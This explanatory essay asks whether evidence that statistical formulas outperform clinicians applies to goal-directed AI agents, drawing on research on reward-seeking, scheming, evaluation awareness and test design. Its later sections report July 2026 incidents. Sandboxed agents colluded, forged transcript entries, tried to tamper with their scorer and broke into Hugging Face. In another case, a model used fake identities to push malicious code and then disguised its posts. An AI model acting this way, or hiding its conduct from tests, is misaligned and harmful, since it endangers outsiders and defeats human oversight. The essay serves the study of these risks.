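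Developers can't infer an agent's learned objective from the reward alone. Levine warns that agents trained to maximise a reward often don't seek reward itself. The coin agent, for example, just ran to the right. But a model that knows something about its own training could learn to work out what earns high marks from the *scorer* (the program or person that grades its work in training or testing) and then provide it.

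### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from behaviour because, when the scorer rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the scorer behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the scorer.

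*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as if certain facts were true, with roughly 4,600 documents for each set of facts. The researchers used these documents instead of stating the scorer's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

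Changing a single belief would leave the result unclear. If a model learns that the scorer likes double quotation marks in computer code and starts using them, it might be trying to get a high score, or it might have guessed that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the scorer preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then compared how often each copy used double quotation marks:

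gap = (rate when the scorer prefers double and users prefer single) − (rate when the scorer prefers single and users prefer double)

A model that sides with the scorer has a positive gap, and a model that sides with users has a negative one.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested three trivial matters of coding style, and set the scorer, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another in pairs. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the scorer, though this rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less.

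They then tried the method on honesty. One copy learned that the scorer rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the scorer rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the scorer rewards honesty | Gap |
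|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Testing only the late copy that believed the scorer rewarded honesty would have shown a model that nearly always kept its word. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which a model could avoid negative consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator. By contrast, if Burgess had changed how he marked the parole rule's predictions, the rule would still have given each man the same number of points as before.

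The study covers only one training run, mostly uses short programming tasks, and tests versions of o3 without safety training, so its percentages don't describe the model the public used. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. But these side effects can't easily explain why the gap grew so much between the early and late versions. The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the scorer was 86 points in one of these models, compared with 33 in the original version, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2 in the original.

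*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, used the same method to look for the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the invented documents may not have worked. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that all reinforcement learning produces models that chase scores.

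### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about this have so far been mostly qualitative.

A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to track this. In a simple form of the equation, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts 20 of every 100 answers by working out what the scorer wants. Those answers get an average score of 0.8, and the others get 0.5. The average score overall is 0.56 and the covariance is 0.048.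 If training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, then after one round:

change in share = 0.048 / 0.56 ≈ 0.086

The share rises from 20 to about 29 percent after the first round, 39 percent after the second, and just over half after the third. In the paper's simulations, traits spread if they went along with high rewards and declined if they went along with low ones, but rewards could not affect a trait that never appeared.

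*Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In an invented example, an agent practices a single game for 1,000 rounds. A habit of running right and a habit of working out what the scorer rewards could each succeed up to 1,000 times. If the rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 games, a habit that works in only one game gets about ten rounds of practice, but working out what the scorer rewards could still succeed in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

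This argument has a gap, because trying to do what the developers want also works in every game, as long as the scorer rewards what they want. Variety should therefore make narrow habits less common, but it doesn't favour pleasing the scorer over helping the developers. Scoring mistakes do favour pleasing the scorer, because then only a model that aims to do so gets the reward. The o3 results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't test it, since Højmark and colleagues didn't compare more and less varied training.

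### Is the difference only one of degree?

Levine writes that "agency comes in degrees", and the thermostat example suggests that he is right. Someone who wants to apply the old studies to AI agents could therefore argue that if no sharp line separates a parole table from a clinic agent, it is hard to say where the old evidence stops applying. Five systems illustrate the range between them.

| System | When it adapts if its outputs start to have different effects | What it can do directly |
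|---|---|---|
| Fixed parole table | Never, unless a person changes it | Give a number |
| Readmission classifier, refitted every year | At the next refit, if the new effects show up in the data | Give a number |
| Recommender trained on viewing time | When its developers next train it | Choose what people see |
| Chatbot | During a conversation, if it learns about the new effects | Write to the person using it |
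| Clinic agent | During a task, including by trying things and seeing what happens | Message patients, book tests, renew prescriptions |

The classifier differs only slightly from the table. Suppose it predicts which patients will return to hospital, and nurses visit everyone it marks as high risk. If the visits work, next year's data will show these patients staying at home, and the refitted classifier will give similar patients lower scores. The classifier's outputs will have influenced its next version. But the refit only adjusts predictions to match what happened. Levine contrasts perception, which changes beliefs to fit the world, with action, which changes the world to fit a goal. A yearly refit doesn't test which scores would make patients easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues' method may label even a trained predictor as an agent with accuracy as its goal, but that goal is fairly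 harmless if the predictor can't become more accurate by changing the outcomes it predicts.

The recommender is closer to a goal-directed agent than it looks. Some researchers worry that recommenders push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable, which makes it easier to find things they will click on. One proposed solution is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues show how this can fail. If developers built the user model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, a change in how recommendations influence people would change the user model, and training would then produce a recommender that chooses differently. The system would still be adapting to its influence on people, even though a standard diagram of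 it suggests otherwise.

The ranking of the five systems is only approximate. A chatbot adapts faster than a recommender, but a recommender with millions of users may have far more influence. The last row also covers a wide range. Levine reports that in 2019, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person seconds about half the time, and that in May 2026 they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 16 hours. Some agents have also taken on goals from other agents, as in the July 2026 hacking of the AI site Hugging Face.

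The reply is right that there is no sharp line, but that doesn't make the inference sound. If the difference is one of degree, people need to know what happens as the degree increases, and the 136 comparisons that Grove and Meehl collected are all at the low end. The o3 results suggest that a lot can change as it increases. The effect of beliefs about the scorer on promise-breaking grew from 16 points in an early version of the model to 78 in a late one.

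Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree helps in deciding where the old evidence is still useful. If a hospital uses a language model only to estimate each patient's risk of readmission, and a nurse reads the number and decides what to do, the model's role is close to that of the parole table. The nurse should probably not overrule it on a hunch. If the hospital then lets the same model renew prescriptions, the old studies are much weaker evidence about what it will do, even though its weights haven't changed.

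## Why does high accuracy not show what a system is aiming at?

Suppose the clinic agent has run follow-up care for a year, and recorded readmissions have fallen by a third. The managers know how the agent did in the recorded cases, but to predict what it will do elsewhere, they need to know what it is aiming at, and several objectives could have produced the same result. An agent aiming for healthy patients would remind them to take their drugs and phone those who had stopped responding. An agent aiming for a low readmission count would do the same, as long as good care was the easiest way to lower the count. The managers would see a difference only if the agent found another way to lower it, such as sending patients to a hospital whose records the clinic never sees.

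A system could have any of many objectives and get the same score on known cases, but those objectives can lead to very different actions in the cases that matter most.

### Several aims behind one record

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines which motivations would lead a system to act in ways that training reinforces. Its example is a coding agent rewarded for passing test cases and for scoring well with a second model that grades its work. Such an agent might want the reward itself. It might instead have an unrelated long-term goal and score well so that developers will deploy it, which would give it more power to pursue that goal. People in AI safety call this *scheming*. The agent might also have no overall goal, only a set of habits that together score well. All three kinds of agent could get top marks. An agent that simply does what its developers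 want could score slightly lower, because a flawed scorer sometimes rewards things they don't want.

The difference between a schemer and an agent with a bundle of habits shows up after training. According to a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a schemer might try to disable oversight once deployed, while an agent with a bundle of habits is unlikely to carry out such an unprecedented plan.

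Static predictors have a milder version of this problem. Many formulas fit the same past cases about equally well but make different predictions about new ones. However, a formula that relies on the wrong clue doesn't search for new ways to exploit it.

Developers can sometimes remove the ambiguity by training on more varied cases. The video-game agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin had only seen levels with the coin at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers put the coin in random places in some training levels, and the more often they did so, the less likely the agent was to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over just the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

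That worked because the researchers already suspected that the agent was confusing the coin with the end of the level. To do the same, the clinic's managers would first have to think of the other hospital. Højmark and colleagues point out that variety also does little against reward-seeking, because training does not correct a system that accurately guesses what its scorer will reward.

### A false report that fits the known facts

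A system can even pass a check against reliable data while giving harmful advice. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a simple example. A hospital knows that a risky treatment will help 40 percent of patients and fail for the other 60 percent. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital can also divide its patients into a group of 40 percent and a group of 60 percent using a fact about each patient, perhaps a pattern in the heartbeat. It doesn't know what the pattern means, so it asks an AI what share of each group the treatment would help. It then treats any group in which the reported share is at least half.

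Everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment, and nobody in the larger group does. The AI has this information and can report it or lie.

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller group (40% of patients) | All need treatment | None need treatment |
| Larger group (60% of patients) | None need treatment | Two thirds need treatment |
| Overall need implied by the report | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 40% | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 40% |
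| Whom the hospital treats | The smaller group | The larger group |
| Actual payoff per patient | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Both reports match the 40 percent that the hospital already knew, so the hospital can't use that figure to tell which one is false. The false report even looks like an improvement, because if it were true, treating the larger group would give a payoff of 0.2. Without the AI, the hospital would have treated nobody and got 0.

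A lie this harmful is possible only when more than a third of patients need treatment. If 30 percent of patients needed treatment and the groups were 30 and 70 percent of patients, the AI would have to claim that at least half of the larger group needed treatment. The hospital would know this was false, because it would imply that at least 35 percent of all patients needed treatment. The AI could still get the hospital to treat the wrong 30 percent, for a payoff of −0.3.

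The hospital doesn't know whether its AI is aligned, but it can limit the AI's influence by choosing which facts to give it. Suppose it gives the AI only a fact that picks out just under 20 percent of patients. In the best case, an aligned AI uses this to identify patients who all need treatment, for a payoff of about 0.2. In the worst case, a misaligned AI gets the same number of patients treated unnecessarily, for a payoff of about −0.2. The misaligned AI can't get the remaining patients treated, because claiming that half of them needed it would push the overall rate above 40 percent.

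Let α be the chance that the AI is misaligned, and suppose the hospital gets the best case if it is aligned and the worst case if it isn't. The average payoffs are then:

- full information: 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α
- limited information: 0.2(1 − α) − 0.2α = 0.2 − 0.4α
- ignoring the AI: 0

Full information is best when α is below one third, and limited information is best when α is between one third and one half. Above one half, the hospital should ignore the AI. These thresholds are surprisingly high, partly because a wrong treatment does no more harm than a right one does good. If the harm were 10 instead of 1, even limited information would be worth providing only if α were below 1 in 11.

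In a revised version of the model, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) lets the AI choose which patients to treat, but the hospital fixes how many the AI may treat. With a quota of 40 percent, the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. A quota is easy to enforce because the hospital only has to count treatments and doesn't need to understand how the AI chose.

Restricting the AI's information can help more. In one of the paper's examples, 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment, and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. If the AI's information could reveal exactly who would benefit, the hospital should ignore the AI. But the hospital could instead choose information that can identify patients who are certain to benefit but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. It then lets the AI treat a sixth of all patients.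 The payoff is 1/6 at best, if they all benefit, and −1/18 at worst, if a third of them do. The weighted average is 1/36, slightly better than ignoring the AI.

Extra information usually helps an ordinary predictor, unless it causes statistical problems such as overfitting. But an AI whose objective is unknown could use the same facts to identify either who needs a treatment or who would suffer from it.

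The model is deliberately extreme. Its misaligned AI knows the truth and aims for the worst outcome for the hospital, and the hospital decides only once. In reality, doctors would notice if a fast-acting drug helped nobody, though they might take years to notice that a treatment meant to prevent strokes was useless. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions to future work. Still, the AI in their 2025 example does harm just by reporting probabilities, because it chooses them for their effect on the hospital, which a parole table can't do even when it is wrong.

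*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also finds that delegating every kind of decision to an agent makes sense only if its values match people's almost perfectly, while delegating particular kinds can make sense even if the agent is moderately misaligned. A clinic could therefore reasonably let an agent book appointments without letting it make all the clinic's other decisions.

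### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

An accuracy figure can also leave out a great deal of harm, even when nobody is lying. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, so it is 95 percent accurate. An error does 1 unit of harm in 990 of the cases and 100 units in the other ten. If the system is equally likely to get any case wrong, its errors do 0.05 × (990 × 1 + 10 × 100) = 99.5 units of harm on average. If the 50 errors include all ten high-harm cases, they do 40 × 1 + 10 × 100 = 1,040 units. A system that made 100 errors, all in low-harm cases, would be 90 percent accurate but would do only 100 units of harm.

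One fix is to weight each error by how serious it is. Recht's argument about averages allows for this, since people can choose any scoring function. The weighting works only if they know which cases are the large ones and check enough of them. A random audit of 100 of the cases would miss all ten large ones about 35 percent of the time.

A formula can also do badly on rare, serious cases, because it has few past examples of them. An agent that pursues a proxy has an additional reason to fail there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fairly healthy patient has a 2 percent chance of returning to hospital and a very sick one has an 80 percent chance. Sending the healthy patient elsewhere lowers the clinic's expected number of readmissions by 0.02, while sending the sick one lowers it by 0.8. If sending either one away takes the same effort, the agent will start with the sick patients, who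 also have the most to lose from being sent to doctors who don't know them. It can do this without aiming to harm them, because its objective gives their health no weight.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies this problem in a mathematical model with limited resources, where the agent's objective includes only some of the things people value. It shows that, under certain conditions, optimising any such incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off without limit. Even a small flaw in the objective can matter. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate step, and its best policy under that reward is to stay there and never go on to the real goal. Similarly, a clinic's agent that is rewarded for booking appointments might keep booking them without helping patients get treated.

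Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this kind of risk comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Acting at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, and the grid would keep running much as it does now. A highly capable agent could do far more damage if its reward depended on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. For example, if each outage counted the same, one nationwide blackout would score better than three brief local ones.

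Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will do catastrophically badly unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. With the right limits on its capabilities, the same agent could be safe and useful. If this is right, a system does not always need less watching as it gets better at its job. However, the proof is about an agent that finds the best possible policy for its reward, and real systems fall short of that.

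There is also evidence that AI systems often fail in a less purposeful way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, while variance is the inconsistent part, such as choosing a different answer on each attempt. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

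This is a good reason to doubt that every AI error serves a hidden objective. If most errors are random, they should look more like the even spread, with its loss of 99.5, than the pattern with a loss of 1,040. But the study tested models such as Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones, and it mostly used tasks with a clear right answer. It also found that combining several attempts made the models' errors more consistent. A developer who uses that method to remove random errors will be left with the systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

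### What passing a test shows

Defenders of the wider inference can reply that good behaviour must count for something. They are right. After a year of good care, the managers should usually be more confident in the clinic agent than they were on its first day. Bayes' rule shows how much more:

odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that a misaligned system passes ÷ chance that an aligned system passes)

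Suppose the managers initially see a 20 percent chance that the agent is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an aligned agent always passes.

| Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 18.4% |
| 100% | 20% |

Passing a test is evidence that an agent is aligned only to the extent that a misaligned agent would have been more likely to fail. The evidence is strong if the test tempts a misaligned agent to misbehave and the agent doesn't know it is being watched. For instance, the managers might give it an apparently unrecorded chance to send a sick patient elsewhere, and secretly record what it does. Passing an exam in medical knowledge is very weak evidence about its aims, because an agent needs to know medicine whether it is aiming for healthy patients or a low count. Most evidence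 that AI beats the human benchmark comes from tests more like the exam.

Passing can even be weak evidence of misalignment. If the scorer makes mistakes, an agent that tries to score well may pass 99 percent of the time, while one that tries to help patients passes 95 percent of the time. If the chance of misalignment was 20 percent before the test, a pass then raises it to 20.7 percent.

Repeating a test may add little evidence about whether an agent is misaligned, because the results may not be independent. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 20 percent and an aligned agent always passes. If a misaligned agent had a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, ten passes would lower the chance of misalignment to 8 percent. Now suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the agent is misaligned and recognises every test, so that it always passes, and a 10 percent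 chance that it is misaligned but clumsier, and passes each test 10 percent of the time. One pass lowers the total chance of misalignment to 12.1 percent, and a second lowers it to 11.2 percent. Further passes cannot bring it below 11.1 percent, because they rule out only the clumsier agent.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes the general point that if two hypotheses about a system's aims predict exactly the same test results, collecting more of those results cannot distinguish between them. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such models are possible but not that they are common. However, researchers have found *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, in models that nobody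 trained this way. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests useful for finding failures and for measuring how a system behaves under the conditions tested.

Tests can become informative again if the system can't tell them from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, models someone who tests an AI without revealing which tasks are tests. As Fudenberg and Liang summarise it, if the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. This result is reassuring while the tests continue, but an agent that behaves well only because any task might be a test would lose that reason if it were told that testing was over.

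*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, argues that a very wide variety of goals could motivate a system to do well in training. It puts the chance of scheming at 25 percent for goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to do it, if developers train them with standard methods. People can also look for evidence in the text that models write while reasoning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes how its author's estimate fell from about 25 percent to about 15 for the first AIs that could make safety research ten times faster. One reason was that models such as DeepSeek's R1 seemed capable of reasoning about takeover plans, yet their written reasoning in ordinary training showed no sign of scheming. By Bayes' rule, a drop of that size implies that the author treated the evidence as about half as likely if the models will scheme as if they won't.

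That seems a reasonable response to surprisingly good behaviour, but a commenter disputed part of the evidence, pointing to a late version of an OpenAI model that tried explicitly and at great length to guess what its reward looked like. The examples came from tests that put pressure on the model to misbehave, and the author agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training. Clean reasoning would also be much weaker evidence if a schemer could plan without writing its plans down. The author still calls 15 percent high and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

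The most informative tests create situations where different aims lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues did this by giving copies of o3 opposite beliefs about what the scorer rewarded.

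## What have AI agents done in tests that a formula could not do?

In July 2026, two cybersecurity evaluations accidentally created situations of that kind. In both, testers gave AI agents difficult tasks, and some agents tried to complete them by attacking people and companies that had nothing to do with the test. Neither evaluation was designed to study agents' goals, but investigators could later review the agents' actions and much of their written reasoning.

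### When the score becomes a target

ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in its own isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox, where it couldn't contact other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

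Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models and investigates incidents, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most of them apparently took no part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

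Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They hesitated to submit it because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look like an honest solution. Some tried to swap the software they had to attack for an easier version, some tried to alter the records of their runs, and others targeted the scoring program.

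The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
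| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

No formula in Grove and Meehl's 136 studies could have treated its own score this way. Burgess's parole rule had no access to the files that later showed whether a man had reoffended. The ExploitGym agents acted on what they believed about their scorer. Because that belief was false, their actions can be explained by what they expected of the scorer but not by how it actually worked. This comes close to meeting Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, but nobody completed the test by correcting the belief in some of the agents and checking whether they stopped.

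According to OpenAI, the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score", so someone who saw only the scores would have missed a break-in at another company. In an earlier case that OpenAI found in its training records, an agent did receive a high reward for cheating. It was supposed to recreate a software package, but it obtained the original and copied it into its answer after briefly considering whether this was allowed. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings for such opportunities more and more often during one training run, and that training reinforced the habit.

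Researchers who study a static predictor can also trust that it will not tamper with the evidence. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, contained false entries that agents had deliberately added. That is roughly 7 percent, and the true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. All the false entries that the investigators noticed were small, obvious trials. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appeared to print SPOOFTEST. Wittman's psychiatrists may also have affected the ratings that researchers judged them by, but perhaps without meaning to, whereas these agents set out to change the record and shared their methods.

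Not every agent tried to get the highest score for itself. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One of them, which still had a very large budget left, concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Others shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. OpenAI believes this unauthorised cooperation began as a generalisation from training in which models worked together on some tasks. The agents also got in one another's way and wasted effort on wrong theories. In that respect, the incident is more like the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect than like the pursuit of a single steady plan, but the agents still got into another company's servers.

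METR found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. They planned their cheats openly in their written reasoning, and they nearly always hoped to fool the automated scorer. This is some evidence that they were not scheming towards a hidden long-term goal. A few agents refused to join the attack, and the group dropped a plan to email a real researcher after one agent objected. But no agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

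METR's account has limits. The transcripts were so long that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, and it made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The rest were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had since restricted access to, so the investigators couldn't rerun it with, for example, a correct description of the scorer.

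### Right answers, wrong conduct

Researchers were able to run that kind of experiment after the second incident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, asking agents to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine out of 43 runs, about one in five.

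In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project to complete its task. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides on changes, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

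During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The researchers then either let the model continue the task in a simulation, where it could harm nobody, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

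After about four factual additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, this had far more effect than the facts did, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 would have done well on this case in a test of judgement. Most of the JAMA essay's evidence comes from such tests. An AI system's answers can be excellent and still be a poor guide to what it will do when it has a job to finish. This gap between answers and actions can't arise with a parole score, because the formula only produces a score and takes no further action.

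Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic. The researchers collected the answers and the attacks in separate runs, so they didn't observe a model admitting the harm and then attacking in the same run.

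Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they considered clearly invalid. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file wasn't evidence either way. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they had too little information about how Anthropic trained the model to be confident.

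Formulas can also be biased, and a parole score might overestimate the risk of one group of men for years. But the score has no goal that an error could serve, so its errors won't cluster in cases where a correct answer would make it stop. If an agent's errors do cluster there, its average accuracy could be very high even though its judgement fails when someone most needs it to hold back.

### What a low attack rate can hide

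To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, but the model could also attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
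|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 attacked at the same rate, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered an attack wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it found no workable way to attack. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the more capable OpenAI models that followed it, did attack, in 7 percent and 32 percent of runs respectively.

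The trend at Anthropic is more encouraging. The Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1 percent of runs. This is a fair argument for relaxing oversight, because it suggests that developers can train the behaviour away. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

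A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *s* of tests and attacks in a share *r* of the others, then:

observed attack rate = (1 − *s*) × *r*

Mythos 5.1's observed rate was 0.3 percent. Different values of *s*, chosen here for illustration, imply very different values of *r*.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Attack rate when it doesn't recognise the test |
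|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

To be as dangerous as Mythos 5 when it thinks nobody is testing it, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise about 99.5 percent of the tests. That is unlikely, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But a model that recognised 90 percent of tests could still attack in 3 percent of similar tasks when it believed it wasn't being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the lower rates to better alignment. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

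Awareness can also bias a test the other way. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely, so 32 percent could overstate the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24 percent of runs and the other models in fewer than 10 percent. Ignoring attacks by models that think they are in a simulation would still be unwise, because in July Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real people.

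Neither problem arises with a static predictor. A parole table gives a prisoner the same total whether a researcher or a parole board adds up the points, so its record on old files is some evidence of how it will score new prisoners, as long as they are similar to the old ones. A test of an agent also has to seem similar to real use from the agent's point of view.

### Searches that found little

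Before the July incidents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already reported that agents often broke the rules and behaved deceptively on hard tasks. METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company or one test, but measuring how common it is would also require a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

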